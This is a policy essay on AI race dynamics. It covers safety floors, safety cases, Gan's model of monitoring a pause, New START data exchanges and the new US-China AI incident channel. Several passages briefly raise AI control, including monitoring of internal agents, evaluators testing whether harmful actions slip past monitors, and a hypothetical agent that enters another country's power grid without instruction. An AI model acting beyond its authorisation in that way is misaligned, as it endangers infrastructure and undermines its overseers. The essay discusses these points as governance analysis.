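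A rule could also cover process instead of triggers. Developers would report how many hours outsiders spent attacking their safeguards, how much of their agents' activity they monitor, and how quickly staff respond to alarms. A rival would learn little about capability from these figures, though a sudden jump in any of them could be a clue.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development, and the results give some evidence that verified safety research can support restraint. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both countries also carry out matched safety research and can verify that the other is doing so. Cooperation lasts longer because the countries gain more from keeping the agreement and less from breaking it. Gan assumed many of the inputs, so the direction of the effect is more informative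 than the exact months.

Hiding safeguard levels from rivals also hides them from people who need to prepare. Hospitals and power companies could use a warning that a model can break into well-defended systems, even if competitors would also learn from it what is possible. A regulator could warn such organisations privately, but the more of them it warned, the sooner competitors would find out.

### Whether there is anything to verify

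The calculation with a floor treats safety as a number that an inspector can read, but nobody knows how to measure it for a real AI system. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the risk. For example, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses is not the probability of a catastrophe. A verified figure that missed the real danger could also make regulators and competitors less careful than they would be with no figure.

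People who work on safety cases reply that safety doesn't have to be a single number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring one from every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify the main hazards and explain how it controls them, and a regulator assesses whether the argument holds for that platform.

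Larkfield's safety case might argue that its internal agents can't cause a disaster because staff would catch them first. The argument depends on several claims, and outsiders could check each with a different method. Attestation could show that the monitoring program was running. Evaluators could try to get harmful actions past it. Auditors could time staff responses to alarms. Compute records could show that no unmonitored agents were running elsewhere.

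A developer's choice of safety argument also affects what its rivals learn. In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that its model is too weak to do serious harm and supports this with capability scores. In a control case, it argues that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it, which requires much less information about capability. But a developer that switches from the first argument to the second reveals that the first no longer works. Developers could avoid this by arguing from control while their models are still weak, just as they could apply safeguards early.

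Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 official review found that its authors had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Developers who write their own cases have a similar reason to look for evidence that supports release, so the assessors should be independent and should try to refute the argument.

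Even good assessors would not produce the exact, comparable figure that the floor calculation assumes. In the scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Those percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no government has tested such a system on AI.

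A safety floor can be useful even if assessors measure safety imperfectly or can check only some precautions. If their judgements could be wrong by up to 0.25, a nominal floor of 0.5 would guarantee only 0.25. With two teams, a ceiling of 1 and an enmity of 1, the disaster risk under public information would then be 0.42, twice the risk with an exact floor but well below the 0.67 with no floor. The risk would also be 0.42 if the precautions assessors could check guaranteed a safety level of 0.25 and a developer cut all the others.

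## Exchanging information between rival states

A regulator can enforce a minimum safety standard on companies in its own country, but nobody can enforce one on both the United States and China. Each government therefore has to use what the other shows it to judge whether holding back is safe. The two could exchange incident reports, safety methods, declarations of computing power, and estimates of their systems' capabilities. Each kind of information affects a race differently, so a government might reasonably share one and withhold another.

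### What each exchange does to a race

Suppose an AI agent run by Larkfield gets into the control system of a Chinese power company without being told to. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for an attack. A prompt warning from Washington, with the details needed to shut the agent out, would make retaliation less likely.

Incident reports can also change how dangerous a race looks. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a safe win is worth 1 to a state, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. Even a state certain to win would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. When the rivals are nearly level and both estimate that C is low, a race is the only stable outcome. Evidence that AI systems escape control could raise both states' estimates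 of C enough to make a joint pause possible.

The evidence has to persuade both states. If only the leader becomes more worried, one possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Incidents also show what AI can do, and in the same model states race more readily when they are sure that superintelligence is achievable. A frightening report could therefore both discourage and encourage racing.

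A state has more reason to share safety methods than capability information with a rival, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would harm both states. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1962, when a senior Pentagon official publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American warheads, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

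In the 2013 race model, a shared method helps if it reduces the speed lost to precautions. If it halves the speed that each side loses per unit of safety, the winner's safety level doubles for any given capability gap, up to the maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.11 to 0.22, which is still low. Gan simulates a case in which both countries finish developing AI that surpasses human experts, and finds that sharing safety knowledge does little during an all-out race. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 99 to 94 percent. If the leader also pauses for a year to do safety research, it falls to 47 percent. Gan chose pessimistic starting risks, so the comparison between scenarios is more useful than the percentages themselves.

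Some safety methods also make models more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful both as a product and as a weapon. Methods for testing models or protecting their weights are safer to share because they add little to what a model can do.

A declaration of computing power would list a state's data centres, the chips in them and its largest training runs. It shows what the state could build next, so it also reveals something about who is ahead. It is most useful in an agreement to slow down, where each side wants to know whether the other has the spare capacity to break the agreement. Gan argues that the visible capability gap is a poor guide to this, because the gap can stay the same while growing computing power makes a secret catch-up faster.

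Capability estimates are the riskiest information for rival states to exchange. In the 2013 model, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the laggard's is 0.8 and their enmity is 0.9, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.47 when each state knows only its own capability. If they exchange accurate estimates, that level falls to 0.11. If the laggard's capability is 0.3 instead, the exchange raises the leader's safety level from 0.47 to 0.67. At this enmity, an exchange makes the race safer only if the laggard has less than about 53 percent of the leader's capability.

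Even then, the model omits that states, unlike companies, can attack each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if China or Russia believes that American AI will soon let the United States threaten its survival. Such a state might strike first, even if its belief is wrong. Telling a rival that it is hopelessly behind could therefore be more dangerous than the race model suggests. Keeping the information inside companies wouldn't necessarily reassure the rival either, because it may treat their achievements as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

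Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy other states. One way is to make public promises, since breaking them would damage its reputation. But a promise made now must hold after the country becomes far more powerful, when it may care less about its reputation and different people may be in charge. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure that a decisive American advantage is possible. A precise capability estimate could remove that doubt.

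### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Declarations are of little use if the other side can't check them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020, in a paper that Gan summarises, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. A state has to show its rival enough to rule out cheating, but the same inspections may show where its weapons are, how it guards them and how to destroy them. If the rival needs to see more than the state is willing to reveal, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

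In Iraq, one of their cases, United Nations inspectors had the right to search for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein feared that they would also help the United States find him. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier, but it was never open enough to convince the United States, which invaded in 2003.

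States accept transparency more easily when it adds little to what a rival already knows. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers. They checked compliance with satellites that were already photographing the silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

The largest data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide. They are so big and use so much electricity that declaring their addresses would give away little. Inspectors who went inside would learn much more, including which power lines and cooling systems the site depends on, how its networks connect to the outside and how staff control access. A hostile state could use this information to sabotage the site or steal the models in it. The same building may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

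Declaring its chips could also embarrass a government that has no secret training run to hide. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny over alleged smuggling. If Chinese data centres contain smuggled chips, an honest declaration with serial numbers would help American officials find the suppliers, so the Chinese government would have a reason to refuse or falsify it.

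Inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a surprise inspection, as long as it finds another way to address the inspectors' concerns. Monitoring a data centre's power supply or using secure hardware to confirm a declared job would follow the same principle. These tools can help even if they are imperfect, but they must reveal much more about compliance than about anything an attacker could use.

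### An agreement with a shrinking response window

Gan's model of a pause shows how much monitoring two rivals might need and when they would no longer be willing to pay for it. In the model, each country fears that the other will advance in secret. The response window is the time a country has to act between the start of its rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive.

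In Gan's model, one country starts six months ahead of its rival. If the leader pauses and the rival secretly continues, the rival needs twelve months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months, even though the capability gap is the same.

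Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret and escapes detection gets 3.2. If its rival detects the advance in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a secret advance within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). Compared with a race, an undetected advance gains 2.2 and a mutual pause gains 1.5. Deterrence therefore requires the chance of escaping detection, exp(−mw), to be at most 1.5/2.2, which means m must be at least 0.383/w.

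Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring cost needed for deterrence | Payoff from pausing, after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
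|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9 in this example. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way. The planned pause is 36 months in every case.

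| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
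| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | It can't start |

To model matched safety research, Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. With half-price monitoring, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8, because the rest of the pause is by then shorter than the time a cheat would need to catch up.

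The last row matters most for the United States and China if they are closely matched. A follower with equal computing power relies on its own research instead of copying, and catches up in 4.4 months. Even then, halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, at least at the start. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Cooperation then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement can start, but if it takes twelve, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

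### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan assumed some of the payoffs without evidence and took the follower's six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the dates shouldn't be used to set the length of a real treaty. Gan also proves that, in general, catch-up time falls towards zero as computing power grows during a pause.

Deterrence in the model also gives limited protection. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a secret advance has only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cared about its survival would probably want a higher chance. To hold the chance of a successful secret advance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the monitoring rate would have to be 0.19 findings a month, at a cost of about 5.2. The countries gain only 1.5 from cooperating, so the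 cost of monitoring would have to fall by a factor of about three and a half. The model also assumes that every finding is true, whereas a false alarm could end the pause when nobody had cheated.

Another assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only reaching that stage first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. The shrinking window is a problem only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a state could use it to attack.

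A country also has to be willing to restart development when it discovers cheating. If racing is dangerous enough, it would rather stay paused and let its rival go ahead, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the example with those from the simulation, including an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. A period of joint safety research before the formal pause might therefore be useful.

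Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the danger of transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. A simple way to include that danger is to suppose that each unit of monitoring also reduces a country's security, on top of the 27 it uses in resources. If the security loss is 6.75, a quarter as much, the window has to be at least 8.6 months and cooperation ends at about month 12. If the loss is more than 20, no agreement can start. Halving the resource cost of monitoring would gain nothing if the new method exposed enough to add a security loss of 13.5, because the total would still be 27.

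One country might be more exposed to attack than the other. The country that fears an attack more stands to lose more from monitoring, and because both must agree to it, that country sets the limit on how much takes place. A state with a few huge data centres near its coast would accept less inspection than one with many scattered sites. Negotiators who want a longer agreement may gain more from monitoring methods that reveal less than from sending more inspectors.

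### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

Rivals can also trade information for restraint directly. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a race in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helps countries with civilian nuclear power.

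The laggard has reason to distrust an offer of payment to stay out of the race, because it falls further behind while it waits and the leader eventually has no need to keep paying. Sharing discoveries gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that these bargains can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

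When being first is worth a great deal, a leader and a laggard will agree to share discoveries only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give it up for a share of the leader's discoveries, while one that is far behind can't credibly threaten to catch up, so the leader has little reason to share.

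This complicates the advice from Gan's model, in which a wider lead makes a pause easier to sustain by giving the leader more time to respond. Sharing is also risky in that model because the follower catches up mainly by copying the leader. The shared discoveries would have to be useful without helping much with the most dangerous systems. Medical models might qualify, but general training methods probably wouldn't.

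The nuclear version of the bargain shows how hard it is to maintain this line. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the episode mainly shows the danger of sharing without inspections.

### What the United States and Russia declared

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, is the most useful nuclear precedent for exchanging data because it worked between rivals that could destroy each other. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each side gave the other a full database of its forces twice a year.

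| What each side declared | How the other side checked | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Every long-range missile and heavy bomber, with its base and a unique identification number | Satellites, and inspectors who read the numbers on site | Where submarines and mobile missiles were at any moment |
| The number of warheads on each missile at an inspected base | Inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads under covers | The design and explosive power of the warheads |
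| Changes to the force, such as a new missile or a move to another base, usually within days | Comparison with the database and satellite images | Warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons, which the treaty didn't limit |

Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. If a tenth of a country's missiles secretly carried extra warheads, checking one random missile at each of ten inspections would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation. That is about twice the chance of detection needed for deterrence in the first year of Gan's pause. By early 2023, the two countries had made more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notices.

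The two governments exchanged the detailed database but released only totals to the public, so each gave its rival information that citizens did not receive. Reporting by AI companies usually works the other way, with regulators supposed to keep a company's reports from its competitors.

New START also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Neither side could use the data to disarm the other, because submarines at sea would survive an attack on every declared base. An AI programme has no equivalent reserve. Its data centres can't move, and a few of them may hold most of its computing power, so a state that declares them shows its rival which sites to attack.

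Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles, and chips could carry identification numbers. But a missile has one purpose, while the same chip can run a hospital's records or train a dangerous model. An accurate count would show how much computing power a country had, but not how it was used.

Two database exchanges a year would also be too slow. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would double between exchanges. According to Gan, Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification also concludes that AI treaties need quick detection and rules that change with the technology. In 1989, American officials assessing the verification of an earlier missile treaty likewise distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having time to respond.

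The New START data exchange continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 but broke down after its full invasion of Ukraine. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States soon stopped too. Both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's forces as closely as before. The treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026.

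India and Pakistan have a simpler arrangement that could suit data centres. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Nobody verifies the lists through inspections, and they don't limit what either country builds, but the exchange has continued through several military crises. The United States and China could begin by exchanging lists of major data centres and promising not to attack them, including by sabotage through computer networks. Neither could verify the promise in advance, but they would have agreed on the places where an intrusion would count as a serious breach.

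### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started by agreeing to communicate about AI incidents. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for this and a regular dialogue, to meet next by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both parts of the agreement but referred to AI throughout, although the White House said the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence".

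In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, a first step towards sharing safety methods. None of these accounts mentions declarations of computing power or capability estimates.

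The governments still have to define an incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. An attacker would also blame a runaway agent, so to be believed, a government would have to back up its message with something an attacker would not give away, such as the agent's activity logs or the means to shut it down.

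In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem of definition by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk starting a war. An equivalent agreement for AI could cover any system operating without authority inside the other country's critical infrastructure, whatever the cause. That wording would let a government send a warning before it knew who was to blame.

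Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November amid disputes over American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made the narrower commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspecting a military command system would expose what a state most wants to hide, so Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that both commitments will remain unverified promises.

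The two governments then scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round, and officials were preparing the next one through their trade talks. Tying the dialogue to trade talks gives it senior attention, but also makes it easier for either side to suspend it during a dispute over tariffs or chips.

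Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. A separate military working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2 and 3 November 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and routine reports of small incidents would build that habit and make silence during a crisis easier to notice.

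Friendlier governments are further along in cooperating on testing. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and five other members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since changed its name to stress measurement and evaluation. Members share testing methods and run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. China is not a member, but Chinese institutions set up a counterpart body in early 2025.

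The network therefore does little to inform rivals about each other, but its exercises are relevant to whether rivals could exchange such information. In the first exercise, the institutes tested a downloadable Llama model and examined how small differences in method affected the scores. Two states that exchanged capability estimates without settling such differences could mistake a difference in testing for a lead. American and Chinese testers could run the same exercise on a downloadable model to learn whether their measurements agree, without revealing anything about either country's private systems.
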